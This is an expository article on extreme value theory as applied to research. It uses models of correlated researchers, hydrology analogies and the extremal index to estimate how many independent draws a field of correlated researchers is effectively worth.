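# Correlated researchers and the effective number of independent draws

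## What does the model of independent research draws predict?

One family of economic models treats research as sampling. Each attempt, such as a new drug compound, a crossed plant or an algorithm, is a draw, a random number that gives the quality of the result. Users adopt only the best result so far, so the state of the art is the largest draw to date, or the best draw. A poor draw costs money but leaves the state of the art unchanged. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest members of a sample, then links progress to the number of draws and to how fast better results become rare. How fast they become rare depends on the upper end of the distribution, called its tail.

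The simplest version of the model assumes that the draws are independent. Real researchers train in the same departments, read the same papers and copy one another's successes, so a thousand of them may find no more than a far smaller number of unconnected researchers would. That smaller number is their effective number of independent draws. Measuring how much correlation reduces discovery requires first knowing what a thousand independent draws would find.

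### From sugarcane to economic growth

Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, took the idea from the history of sugarcane. Once breeders had learned to make cane flower, they could grow seedlings from random crossings, test them and propagate the best. At the research station in Barbados, this worked well at first but later produced few new varieties. The station released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, one between 1914 and 1928, and one important and three minor ones between 1928 and 1939. In 1929 the breeders also began deliberately crossing plants for desired traits, and that programme yielded 14 commercially important varieties in a decade. Over the same years, the old programme needed 13,000 seedlings for each success. The new one needed 1,800 for each of its first five and 2,700 for each of the next nine.

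Evenson and Kislev read this as search within a distribution, with diminishing returns, followed by a move to a better distribution. In their model, applied research draws from a distribution, while basic research shifts that distribution or opens a new one. If both proceed at constant rates, technology in use eventually improves at the pace of basic research, and more drawing only narrows the gap between technology in use and basic research. If basic research stops, the expected gain from one more trial eventually falls below its cost, and they call such a field technologically exhausted.

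Two decades later, Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, applied the same device to a whole economy. Research employment in the United States had grown sixfold over four decades, yet patenting and productivity growth had both stayed roughly constant. This is what one would expect if every new technique has to beat the best existing one, as the arithmetic below shows. The model is still used. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, analyse rivals who pay for each draw and compete for a fixed prize, and mention drug screening and the tuning of model architectures at AI laboratories as settings similar in spirit.

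### The distribution of the best draw

Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw comes out at x or below. The best of n draws is at or below x exactly when all n of them are, so

P(best of n ≤ x) = P(draw 1 ≤ x, draw 2 ≤ x, …, draw n ≤ x).

This holds for any draws whatever. If the draws are independent, the joint probability on the right is the product of the separate probabilities, and if they all come from the same distribution, every factor equals F(x). Hence

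P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)^n.

Suppose a single attempt has a 1% chance of clearing some bar, so F(x) at the bar is 0.99. The probability that at least one of ten attempts clears it is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With a hundred attempts the probability is 63%, and with a thousand it is almost 100%. This increase comes entirely from the number of attempts, and it depends on each attempt having an independent chance.

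As n grows, F(x)^n falls towards zero at any level x that a single draw can exceed, because the best draw keeps moving up. To get a stable shape, the scale has to be shifted and stretched as n grows. *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026) shows this for an exponential distribution with mean 1, where F(x) = 1 − e^(−x). With x = ln n + z, F(x)^n becomes (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows. This limit is the Gumbel distribution, which does not depend on n. Once n is large, increasing it further therefore raises the typical best draw in line with ln n but leaves the spread around that level almost unchanged.

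For independent draws only three such limiting families exist. The theorem is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages. The tail decides which family applies, and *Exact extreme, order and sum statistics* (2023) gives the conditions:

- Gumbel, when the probability of high values falls off faster than any power law. Normal and exponential distributions belong here.
- Fréchet, when it falls off as a power law without an upper limit, as in the Pareto distribution. A result twice as good is then rarer by the same factor wherever one starts.
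- Weibull, when there is a hard ceiling and the density near it behaves like a power of the remaining distance. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is the plainest case.

A distribution's family does not by itself determine the pace of progress. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, points out that the Gumbel family is broad. It includes the lognormal distribution, whose best draw grows faster than any power of ln n, and the Gompertz distribution, whose best draw grows only as fast as the logarithm of ln n.

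### How the best draw grows with n

Suppose draws have an exponential tail with scale β and a lowest possible value of zero, so that β is the mean draw. The expected best of n draws is then exactly β(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is close to β(ln n + 0.577). The sum can be derived by treating the draws as the lifetimes of n light bulbs. The first failure comes after β/n on average, because n bulbs are at risk. The next takes a further β/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which lasts another β. Adding these waits gives the average longest lifetime. Evenson and Kislev use the same sum. The n-th draw adds β/n, so the hundredth adds a hundredth as much as the first.

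If draws come from a Pareto tail with index a, each has probability x^(−a) of exceeding x. About one draw in n therefore exceeds n^(1/a), so the best of n draws grows in proportion to n^(1/a), and each tenfold increase in the number of draws multiplies it by the same factor. Kortum (1994) therefore needed the Pareto case in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, the forerunner of his 1997 article, because no other distribution within his model turns a constant flow of patents into steady percentage growth. He reports that econometric estimates of 1/a were generally below 0.1, however, which implies that the tail is not very heavy. At 0.1, ten times as many draws raise the best by only 26%.

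Jones argues that growth does not require a Pareto tail. If ideas are combinations of ingredients, each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, and such a rapid increase in the number of draws can produce exponential growth even from a normal or exponential distribution. His argument changes how many draws an economy makes, but not how the best draw depends on that number.

The normal distribution has the thinnest tail of the three. Its best draw grows roughly as √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, but Pruszczyk and Schehr remark that the corrections for finite samples are particularly large. The exact expectation is the integral of x times the density of the maximum, n·f(x)·F(x)^(n−1), where f is the density of one draw and F is its cumulative distribution function. Numerical integration gives 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.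 The √(2 ln n) formula gives 2.15, 3.03 and 3.72, about half a standard deviation too high in each case. It describes how growth slows well enough, but it should not be used to estimate the value of the best draw.

The table sets out expected best draws, all computed from F(x)^n.

| Tail of a single draw | Growth with n | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | approaches 1, gap 1/(n + 1) | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
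| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | roughly √(2 ln n) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential (multiples of β) | ln n + 0.577 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 |
| Pareto, a = 2, lowest value 1 | proportional to √n | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56.1 |

In the normal case, going from 10 researchers to 100 raises the best result by 0.97 of a standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by another 0.73. Improving on the best of 1,000 by one standard deviation would take roughly fifty times as many draws. In the Pareto row, each tenfold increase roughly triples the best result, so a miscount of the independent draws would matter much more.

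### What is left for the next entrant

The chance that a new draw sets a record is the same for every continuous distribution F, whatever the shape of its tail. If we add one more draw to n earlier draws from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest, since nothing distinguishes the last from the others. The new draw therefore beats the best of the first n with probability 1/(n + 1), which is one in ten after 9 draws and one in a thousand after 999.

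Kortum builds his account of patenting on this rule. The I-th idea for a given product is patentable only if it surpasses all earlier ones, which happens with probability 1/I. The expected number of patentable ideas among the first I is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/I, again about ln I + 0.577. The first thousand ideas yield 7.5 patentable ones on average, and the next nine thousand add only 2.3. Research effort must grow exponentially to produce patentable ideas at a constant rate, so a sixfold rise in research employment can leave patenting flat. Jones adds that the rule still holds approximately when the quality of the best idea so far is known. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats it is 1/K times a random factor that averages one and reflects whether that best idea was a lucky or unlucky result for K draws.

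The sugarcane figures match the model only roughly. At the stated ratios, the first five successes of the new Barbados programme took about 9,000 seedlings and all fourteen took about 33,300. If every success had been a new record from one fixed distribution, the expected number of records between those two points would have been ln(33,300/9,000), or about 1.3, but the breeders had nine successes. The gap may arise because a commercially important variety only has to be good enough for some soil or climate, not the best cane ever grown, and because breeders who choose their crosses can shift the distribution as they go. The Barbados figures are therefore good evidence for diminishing returns within a method, but weak evidence for the exact 1/(n + 1) rate.

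The average size of the improvement when a new record is set also depends on the tail. With an exponential tail, a new record beats the old one by β on average, however high the old one was, so the expected gain from one fresh draw is β/(n + 1). With a Pareto tail, the average improvement is a constant percentage of the old record, provided a exceeds 1. Late records can then be very large in absolute terms, but they are no more frequent than with an exponential tail.

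More generally, an entrant with m independent draws takes the lead over a field with n existing draws with probability m/(n + m). A newcomer with 100 draws has about a 9% chance against a field that has made 1,000. A new entrant to a crowded field should therefore have little chance of taking the lead. The claim that competition among many AI laboratories will make progress gradual rests on the same reasoning.

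### Where independence enters

These results assume that the draws are independent, which makes the probability that all n are at or below x equal to the product F(x)^n. If all n researchers made exactly the same attempt, that probability would be F(x), and the best of n would have the same distribution as a single draw. The 1/(n + 1) rule needs a somewhat weaker assumption, that the newcomer is interchangeable with those already in the field. It fails for a newcomer who searches independently of a field whose members resemble one another, and the gain from a fresh draw then has to be recalculated.

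Research departs from independence in at least three ways. The most basic is shared methods. For example, before sugarcane breeding programmes existed, growers propagated cane from cuttings, so the plants were genetically identical apart from rare natural crossings. A plantation could have any number of plants and still offer very few distinct observations, as Evenson and Kislev note. Similarly, laboratories that run the same technique on the same materials may add few distinct observations.

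Shared beliefs about where to look can also make draws correlated. In Kortum's model, each idea applies to a random product, with all products equally likely. He describes this as a strong assumption that lets him avoid difficult questions about who searches where. Actual researchers choose where to search, and those who agree on which direction is promising crowd into it. If they are wrong, they get poor draws together.

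Third, the model leaves out copying. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's contests, players never see one another's draws, so they can't learn from rivals. Kortum also leaves out knowledge spillovers between researchers, for simplicity and not because he thinks they are unimportant. Jones puts an exponent λ on the number of researchers, where a value below 1 allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers raises the flow of newly evaluated ingredients by only 41%. But this adjusts only the number of draws. The quality of each recipe in his model is still independent of the others, whereas a researcher who starts from a rival's published result produces a draw that tends to be good when the rival's was good and bad when it was bad.

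## How many independent draws are correlated researchers worth?

Hydrologists have a working answer to a problem of the same form. An engineer responsible for several reservoirs wants to know the chance that extreme rain falls on at least one of them in a given year, but a storm that fills one reservoir often fills its neighbours too. Dales and Reed (1989), in *Regional flood and storm hazard assessment*, therefore asked how many independent sites would carry the same collective risk. They estimated this "equivalent number of independent sites" from annual maximum rainfalls in the UK, and found that it depended strongly on the number and density of the sites. We can apply the idea to research by replacing the sites with researchers and the depth of rain with the quality of a result.

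### Two definitions of the effective number

Suppose that n draws each have the distribution F but depend on one another in some way. In the hydrologists' method, as Smith (1990), in *Max-Stable Processes and Spatial Extremes*, describes it, the largest of them has the distribution

P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)^N_e.

N_e is the effective number of independent draws. It equals n when the draws are independent and 1 when they are all the same draw, and it need not be a whole number. Taking logarithms gives a way to calculate it:

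N_e = ln P(best of n ≤ x) / ln F(x).

If a hundred researchers each have an independent 1% chance of clearing a bar, at least one will clear it about 63% of the time. If correlation lowers that to 10%, the effective number of independent draws is N_e = ln 0.90 / ln 0.99, or about 10.5.

Smith calls the method convenient but says it lacks a firm theoretical basis. The difficulty is visible in the formula, which has a single N_e on one side and a level x on the other. The calculated N_e can vary with x, as it does for normal draws.

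The other natural definition avoids the problem by comparing only averages. If m(k) is the expected best of k independent draws, then N_e is the k for which m(k) equals the expected best of the n correlated draws. This always gives one number, but it doesn't capture how much the best draw varies around its mean, which usually also differs between correlated and independent draws. Matching averages is useful for estimating how good the state of the art will be, and matching at a level is useful for estimating how likely anybody is to get as far as x.

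### A part that everyone shares

The simplest model of correlated research splits each draw in two:

draw i = √ρ · S + √(1−ρ) · E_i.

S and all the E_i are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. S is common to all researchers and might represent the fruitfulness of a technique they all learned as students. E_i is specific to researcher i and covers skill, luck and the details of the experiment. The weights in this common-factor model keep the variance of each draw at 1 and make the correlation between any two draws equal to ρ. The model is fairly general, because equally correlated normal draws always split into independent normal parts, a fact that *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) treats as well known.

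Since S adds the same amount to every draw, it has no influence on who comes first. The winner is whoever has the largest E_i, and

best draw = √ρ · S + √(1−ρ) · (largest E_i).

S is zero on average, so the expected best draw is √(1−ρ) · m(n). Correlation shrinks it by the factor √(1−ρ). To turn this into a number of draws, we can use the approximation m(n) ≈ √(2 ln n):

√(1−ρ) · √(2 ln n) = √(2 ln n^(1−ρ)).

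The right-hand side is the expected best of n^(1−ρ) independent draws, so N_e = n^(1−ρ) to leading order. A hundred researchers with ρ = 0.5 are worth 100^0.5, or 10, independent draws.

This estimate is too low, because the error of √(2 ln n) in small samples doesn't cancel. Matching the expected values directly, the best of a hundred correlated draws averages 0.707 × 2.51 = 1.77 standard deviations, about the same as the best of 16 independent draws. Correlation therefore removes the equivalent of 84 of the 100 draws, but it lowers the state of the art by only 0.73 of a standard deviation on average. The loss is small because the normal distribution has a thin tail, so the expected best changes slowly with the number of draws.

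F describes a draw before anyone knows whether the shared technique is any good, so it includes the variation in S. Within a single field, S is the same for everyone, so comparing researchers with their colleagues would show only the spread of the E_i. An independent draw in the sense of N_e comes from someone with a new S as well as a new E, not from another colleague trained in the same laboratory.

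The factor √(1−ρ) depends only partly on the draws being normal. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives an upper bound on the expected largest of any n variables with mean zero, whatever their distribution. The bound is computed from the sum of their variances minus n times the variance of their average. For draws with variance 1 and equal correlation ρ, it is √(1−ρ) · (n−1)/√n, so the shared part drops out here too. But the bound is loose for normal draws (9.9 for a hundred independent ones, against the actual 2.51), so it doesn't support the exponent in n^(1−ρ), which comes from the normal tail.

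### Why an average loses more than a maximum

Survey statisticians have a much better known correction for correlated observations, Kish's effective sample size:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

For a hundred draws with ρ = 0.5, Kish's formula gives 2, while matching the expected best gives 16. Both are right, but Kish's formula is about the average of the draws, not the best one. In the common-factor model the average has variance ρ + (1−ρ)/n, and an average of k independent draws has variance 1/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the formula. As n grows, the personal parts E_i cancel out in the average but S remains, so the variance never falls below ρ, which keeps Kish's number from rising above 1/ρ.

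Taking the maximum picks out the largest E_i, whereas averaging cancels them against each other, so the personal part contributes more to the maximum as the field grows. S moves the maximum up or down but doesn't change its expected value. With ρ = 0.5, going from 100 researchers to 10,000 raises N_e from 16 to about 190, while Kish's number stays at 2.

The table gives the values for a hundred draws at several correlations, computed from the formulas above.

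| Correlation ρ | Expected best (standard deviations) | N_e by matching expected best | n^(1−ρ) | Kish's number, for averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 70 | 63 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 16 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The row for ρ = 0.1 shows how misleading the wrong correction can be. At that correlation, the average of a hundred forecasters is about as reliable as the average of nine independent ones. But a hundred researchers with the same correlation who are looking for the best drug lose less than a third of their effective draws.

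Some other ways to reduce a correlation matrix to one number also don't suit a maximum. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) studies analysts who try many trading strategies on the same past data and report the most successful one. It calculates the effective number of strategies by dividing the square of their actual number by the sum of all squared entries in their correlation matrix. If all pairs have the same correlation ρ, this becomes n / (1 + (n−1)ρ²). With ρ = 0.5, the result is 3.9 for a hundred draws and can never exceed 4, even though the expected best keeps growing as draws are added. Nikolopoulos applies this count to strategies that come in families, where the number of families can grow too, and explicitly doesn't claim that it governs extremes for every correlation matrix.

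### The duplication exponent in growth models

The form n^(1−ρ) resembles L^λ, the discounted number of researchers in the line of growth models that Jones began in 1995. If we treat N_e as the input to research, λ corresponds to 1−ρ, so λ = 0.5 implies a correlation of 0.5 between any two researchers.

This is an interpretation, since those models set λ directly and contain no correlation between draws. It gives λ a meaning that one could in principle check against data on individual researchers. It also works tolerably well when n is not very large. At ρ = 0.5, doubling a field from 100 to 200 researchers raises N_e from 16 to about 24, a gain of 46%, which is close to the 41% that λ = 0.5 implies.

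The analogy is imperfect because L^λ in the growth models governs the yearly flow of new ideas, while N_e describes the best of one set of draws. If the shared part S lasts for decades, next year's researchers are also correlated with this year's, and applying the exponent separately to each year would count too many draws. The exponent 1−ρ also applies to normally distributed draws that share one common factor, so an estimate of λ from growth data would not by itself show how strongly researchers are correlated.

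### The effective number rises with the level

The definition that matches probabilities at a level x uses the probability that all n draws stay at or below x. In the common-factor model, we can find this probability by fixing S, multiplying the n separate probabilities, and averaging over S. Numerical integration for n = 100 and ρ = 0.5 gives the following results.

| Level x (standard deviations) | One draw exceeds x | Best of 100 correlated draws exceeds x | Best of 100 independent draws exceeds x | N_e at x |
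|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84% | almost 100% | 11 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 38% | 90% | 21 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 43 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.23% | 0.32% | 72 |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.0026% | 0.0029% | 92 |

So a hundred correlated researchers are worth 11 independent ones for clearing a modest bar and 92 for clearing a very high one. Matching averages gives 16, which lies between the values for bars at one and two standard deviations, the range where the best of these correlated draws usually falls.

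Correlated draws count almost in full at very high levels because usually only one researcher reaches them. Suppose one researcher has reached level x. This is evidence that S is high, so another researcher's draw now has mean ρx instead of zero, and standard deviation √(1−ρ²). To reach x too, it must lie at least x·√((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) standard deviations above its new mean. With ρ = 0.5 and x = 2, the probability of this is 12%, so we can expect about a dozen of the other 99 researchers to reach x as well, and their successes are redundant. At x = 5 the probability is 0.2% and usually nobody else reaches x. Results this high come mostly from extraordinary personal parts, which the researchers don't share.

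Sibuya proved in 1960 that the extremes of jointly normal draws with any correlation below 1 become independent as the level rises, so N_e tends to n. The convergence can be very slow. With ρ = 0.9, if one researcher reaches five standard deviations, each of the others still has a 13% chance of having done the same.

Hydrologists had tested their methods on simulated rainfall with normal dependence between sites, and had concluded that dependence mattered less than differences between the sites. Smith uses Sibuya's result to warn that these simulations may understate the problem, because normal dependence fades at exactly the levels where dependence could do damage. In research too, if the shared part has a heavier tail than the personal one, for instance because a new instrument occasionally makes everyone's work far better at once, the highest results may occur together, and N_e need not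 approach n.

Which of these happens is an empirical matter, and there is some evidence from rainfall. Smith reports that N_e, calculated separately at each level, often varies in practice. Dales and Reed found that return period, the average number of years between events of a given size, had only a lesser effect. But Defra's *Reservoir Safety* (2013), a study for the UK environment ministry, introduced a model in which rain gauges become more independent of one another as the return period increases. Engineers had complained that the existing method gave implausibly large 10,000-year rainfalls, in many places well above the estimated physical maximum. The new estimates for long return periods were generally lower, which the report attributes to the better treatment of dependence between gauges. If a network contains more independent gauges at high levels than the old method allowed, its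 record rainfall is rarer than it seemed, so the 10,000-year rainfall must be smaller.

We can't assume that an N_e estimated from ordinary research results also applies to breakthroughs. If the draws are normal, the estimate will be too low. A field whose typical best result matches that of 16 independent researchers has nearly three times as many chances as they do at a result three standard deviations above the mean.

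### Can researchers be worth more than their number?

For normal draws, Slepian's inequality settles the direction of the effect. Take two sets of n jointly normal draws with the same means and variances, and suppose that every pair in set A is at least as strongly correlated as the corresponding pair in set B. Then, for every level x,

P(best of A ≤ x) ≥ P(best of B ≤ x).

Increasing the correlations between draws never makes the best draw more likely to exceed a given level. Comparing n correlated draws with n independent ones therefore shows that the effective number of independent draws, N_e, is at most n when no correlation is negative and at least n when none is positive.

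This inequality depends on the draws being normal. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias* also compares the largest expected best that a given total variance permits under different kinds of dependence. Independence and non-negative correlation allow the same maximum for two draws, but for many draws non-negative correlation allows up to 41% more. The bound is attained in an unusual case where chance lifts exactly one draw above the rest and a shock common to all of them cancels the negative correlation this would otherwise create. These draws are uncorrelated but not independent, because exactly one of them succeeds each time. A correlation coefficient can't detect this pattern, which is roughly what a sensible division of labour would produce.

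Suppose exactly one of 200 possible approaches works, and a hundred researchers each try one. If they choose independently and at random, some approaches get several researchers and others none, and the field has a 39% chance of finding the one that works. If they each try a different approach, the chance rises to 50%. Each researcher's chance is still 1 in 200, but N_e is now ln 0.5 / ln 0.995, or about 138. If there were only a hundred approaches and each researcher tried a different one, the field would be certain to succeed, which no finite number of independent draws could match.

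The benefit of dividing labour is limited, however. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) proves that the best of several independent normal draws exceeds any level of zero or more with at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the probability that the same draws could reach under any pattern of dependence. If each of n draws exceeds the level with probability q, the best exceeds it with probability at most nq under any dependence, and at least 1 − e^(−nq) if the draws are independent. The ratio of the second bound to the first is lowest when nq = 1, as when a hundred researchers face a hundred approaches. Coordination can therefore multiply the chance of success by at most 1.58.

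Dividing up the work barely helps when results are rare. If nq is 0.01, independent researchers almost never duplicate a success, so there is little duplication to remove and N_e exceeds n by only half a percent. Dividing up the work helps most when the field as a whole has a fair chance of succeeding and would otherwise waste effort on repeats.

Correlation also can't be very negative if it is the same between all pairs. The variance of the sum of n draws can't be negative, which rules out any ρ below −1/(n−1). For a hundred researchers that limit is about −0.01, which gives an N_e of 104. The larger gains in the example come from dependence in who succeeds, which a pairwise correlation barely reflects. Smith notes that estimates implying negative dependence between sites are comparatively rare in rainfall data, and it seems unlikely to be much more common among competing research groups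 when no one assigns the work.

### Researchers grouped by method

Assuming a single factor common to everybody is a crude way to model a scientific field, because researchers who use the same method have more in common with each other than with those who use a different one. The crudest correction is to count each group as one draw. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) describes a version of this for variables that are correlated only over a distance ξ. Dividing N such variables into N/ξ blocks and treating the blocks as independent reduces the problem to N/ξ draws. Each of these draws is the best of its block rather than an ordinary draw from F, so counting each group as a single researcher would ignore the competition inside it.

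A model from physics keeps both levels. Bernard Derrida introduced the generalised random energy model in 1985 to study spin glasses, magnetic materials with disordered interactions. Translated into research, it gives every method a quality of its own and every researcher a personal part:

draw = √a · (quality of the method) + √(1−a) · (personal part).

Both parts are independent standard normal variables, so two researchers have correlation a if they use the same method and zero if they don't. Let there be n^κ methods, each used by n^(1−κ) researchers. With 10,000 researchers, there is one method if κ = 0, ten if κ = 0.25 and a hundred if κ = 0.5.

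The best of n independent draws lies at about √(2 ln n). In a draw that high, the method on average contributes a·√(2 ln n), because it accounts for a share a of the variance. But the field has only n^κ methods, and the best of them contributes only about √(2aκ ln n). Comparing the two expressions, we find that a good enough method exists when a is at most κ. The field then does as well as n independent researchers, to leading order, in spite of the correlation. When a exceeds κ, there are too few methods. The best the field can do is to combine the best method with the best researcher who uses it, at

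√(2 ln n) · (√(aκ) + √((1−a)(1−κ))).

Squaring the bracket gives the exponent of the effective number:

- if a > κ, N_e is of order n to the power (√(aκ) + √((1−a)(1−κ)))²;
- if a ≤ κ, N_e is of order n.

With one method, κ is zero and the exponent is 1−a, as in the common-factor model.

Kistler (2014), in *Derrida's random energy models*, works through the case κ = 1/2, where the dividing line is at a = 1/2. Kabluchko and Klimovsky (2014), in *Generalized Random Energy Model at Complex Temperatures*, treat any number of levels with any sizes and variances. The contributions √(2aκ ln n) and √(2(1−a)(1−κ) ln n) are the two-level case of terms in their formula. They also state the ordering condition, which here is a > κ. When it fails, one has to merge levels before applying the formula, and merging the two levels here leaves a single field of independent draws.

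Kistler shows that the leading results differ on the two sides of the line. When there are few methods and they matter a great deal, the leading results all come from the few best methods. When there are many methods, two top results almost never share one, and the winner is someone who used a good method, though not the best available, and had exceptional personal luck. There are so many good methods that someone using one of them gets that lucky.

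These results are for very large n, and the exponents are not yet reliable at n = 10,000. The table compares them with values computed by matching expected maxima, for 10,000 researchers and a = 0.5.

| Methods | Researchers per method | N_e by matching expected best | Leading-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | about 190 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 2,100 | 5,400 |
| 100 | 100 | about 6,300 | 10,000 |

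The formula is off by a factor of two or more in the first two rows, too low in one and too high in the other, but the main conclusion still holds. 10,000 researchers who share one method are worth slightly less than 200 who each have their own. Spreading the 10,000 over ten methods multiplies their worth by eleven, whereas doubling their number within the one method would multiply it by less than one and a half. The gain from diversity grows when methods matter more. At a = 0.9, 10,000 researchers are worth between five and six independent draws if they share one method, and about 97 if they are spread over ten.

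The example with ten methods also shows that the same average correlation lowers N_e more when it is concentrated in a few large groups. Each researcher has a correlation of 0.5 with a tenth of the others and none with the rest, which averages 0.05. If every pair had a correlation of 0.05, the field would be worth about 6,800 independent draws instead of 2,100.

All this generously assumes that the methods are independent, equally promising in advance and equally popular, and that nobody switches methods after seeing how well one works. In real fields, researchers crowd into favourite methods. If nearly everyone used one of the ten methods, the effective number would fall most of the way back to 190, even though all ten would still be in use. Ten methods that all depend on the same theory or dataset are also correlated, so they count for fewer than ten independent ones.

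The model also puts each researcher in exactly one group, but a laboratory may share its instrument with one set of rivals and its theory with another. *On a nonhierarchical version of the generalized random energy model* allows such overlaps and finds that the overlapping model behaves like one of the nested models made by merging its labels. That nested model is the one with the lowest free energy, a quantity from which physicists can calculate the level of the maximum.

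Some overlaps are nearly harmless. Heiny, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications*, study normal draws labelled by pairs of items. Two draws have correlation r if they share one item and are independent otherwise. If each draw is a project that combines two ingredients, a hundred ingredients make 4,950 projects, each correlated with 196 others. The largest possible r is 1/2. For any fixed r below that, the value of the best project has the same limiting distribution as if all the projects were independent. This breaks down only when r approaches 1/2 fast enough as the number of ingredients grows. At r = 1/2, a project is worth just the sum of its ingredients, so the best project combines the two best ingredients.

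## What does extreme value theory say about dependent draws?

The common-factor model describes researchers who all draw at the same time. A field also keeps drawing year after year, and each year's results usually resemble the previous year's. Extreme value theory has separate measures for dependence between researchers and dependence over time. The extremal coefficient is the effective number of independent draws among a fixed set of researchers at one time. The extremal index is the factor by which dependence over time reduces the effective number of draws in a sequence.

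Both are single numbers that hold at every high level, but N_e usually varies with the level. For correlated normal draws, it rises as the level rises. N_e is the same at every high level only under certain conditions, which research does not always meet.

### Researchers working at the same time

In some joint distributions, P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)^N_e with the same exponent N_e at every x. Smith calls this exponent the extremal coefficient. Strokorb and Schlather (2015) describe it in *An exceptional max-stable process fully parameterized by its extremal coefficients* as the effective number of independent variables in the set.

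The exponent is constant if each researcher's figure is the best of a very large number of attempts. A rain gauge's annual maximum is the largest of 365 daily totals, and a laboratory's best result of the year may be the best of hundreds of experiments. If the joint distribution of such maxima converges, its limit is a multivariate extreme value distribution, and all such distributions have a constant exponent. Smith prefers the extremal coefficient to an ordinary correlation because a correlation changes when quality is measured on another scale, such as a logarithmic one. Draws with a very heavy tail may also have no finite variance, which leaves their correlation undefined.

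Smith's rainfall model, which builds the maxima from independent storms, illustrates what the coefficient counts. Each storm has a size and a footprint, which determines how much of it falls at each site, and the maximum at a site is the most that any storm brings there. In research, a storm could be a new idea, and its footprint could be how much each laboratory can make of it. If every idea reaches exactly m of n laboratories and serves those m equally well, and no laboratory is favoured overall, the extremal coefficient is n/m. So if each idea reaches ten of a hundred laboratories, the hundred are equivalent to ten independent ones.

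The logistic model, which Gumbel introduced in 1960, allows for a more varied pattern of sharing. If we measure quality on a scale where each draw has the Fréchet distribution F(x) = e^(−1/x), the model is

P(draw 1 ≤ x_1, …, draw n ≤ x_n) = exp(−(x_1^(−1/α) + … + x_n^(−1/α))^α),

with α between 0 and 1. If the level is x for everybody, the sum is n·x^(−1/α), and raising it to the power α gives n^α/x. Therefore

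P(best of n ≤ x) = e^(−n^α/x) = F(x)^(n^α).

A group of n researchers counts as n^α independent draws. When α = 1, the researchers are independent, and as α approaches 0, they all make the same draw. At α = 0.5, 100 researchers count as 10 independent draws, and 10,000 count as 100.

The factor n^α resembles the n^(1−ρ) of the common-factor model, but it is exact and holds at every level because of the tail of the part that researchers share. We can construct the logistic model by giving each researcher a personal part E_i and multiplying it by a shared part T. The E_i have a Fréchet distribution with tail index 1/α, so the best of n of them has the same distribution as n^α times a single one. Multiplying them all by T leaves this factor unchanged. T has tail index 1, so its tail is heavier than that of the E_i, and the very highest results come mostly from T.

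With α = 0.5, if one researcher passes a very high bar, each of the others has a 59% chance (2 − 2^α) of passing it too, however high the bar is. For normal draws with ρ = 0.5, the corresponding chance is about 0.3% at five standard deviations and keeps falling as the bar rises. So if the shared part has the heavier tail, a field's most extreme results tend to occur together, and N_e doesn't rise back toward the number of researchers at high levels.

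The extremal coefficient stays the same if we change the scale of quality, so we can use it with any tail. If a hundred correlated researchers are equivalent to ten independent ones, the expected best draw falls from 5.19β to 2.93β with an exponential tail, and from 17.7 to 5.7 with a Pareto tail of index 2.

The coefficients for every pair of researchers do not determine the coefficient for the whole field. Suppose each laboratory's draw is the larger of a shared idea, with weight w, and a private idea, with weight 1 − w. Strokorb and Schlather's formula for models of this kind adds up the largest weight that each idea has at any laboratory, which gives w + n(1 − w) for n laboratories. With w = 0.586, two laboratories count as 1.41 independent draws, just as in the logistic model with α = 0.5. But a hundred laboratories count as 42, compared with 10 in the logistic model, because each additional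 laboratory brings an independent private idea. Strokorb and Schlather therefore work with a function that gives a coefficient for every subset of laboratories.

### A sequence of attempts

Now let X_1, X_2, … be successive attempts, and M_n the best of the first n. The sequence is stationary if any stretch of it has the same joint distribution as an equally long stretch later on. To study its maximum, we choose a level u_n that rises with n in such a way that the expected number of exceedances settles at some value τ:

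n(1 − F(u_n)) → τ.

For independent attempts, P(M_n ≤ u_n) is F(u_n)^n, or about (1 − τ/n)^n, which tends to e^(−τ). In 1983 Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, extended earlier results by Loynes and Chernick for dependent sequences. Under a weak condition, if the probability has a limit, it must be

P(M_n ≤ u_n) → e^(−θτ),

with the same θ for every τ. He named θ the extremal index. It lies between 0 and 1, and since F(u_n)^n tends to e^(−τ), the formula means that P(M_n ≤ u_n) is close to F(u_n)^(nθ). So n dependent attempts act like nθ independent ones.

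For example, suppose each of a thousand attempts has a 0.2% chance of clearing a bar, so τ = 2. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none clears it is e^(−2), or 14%. With θ = 0.25, that chance rises to e^(−0.5), or 61%, even though the expected number of successes is still two.

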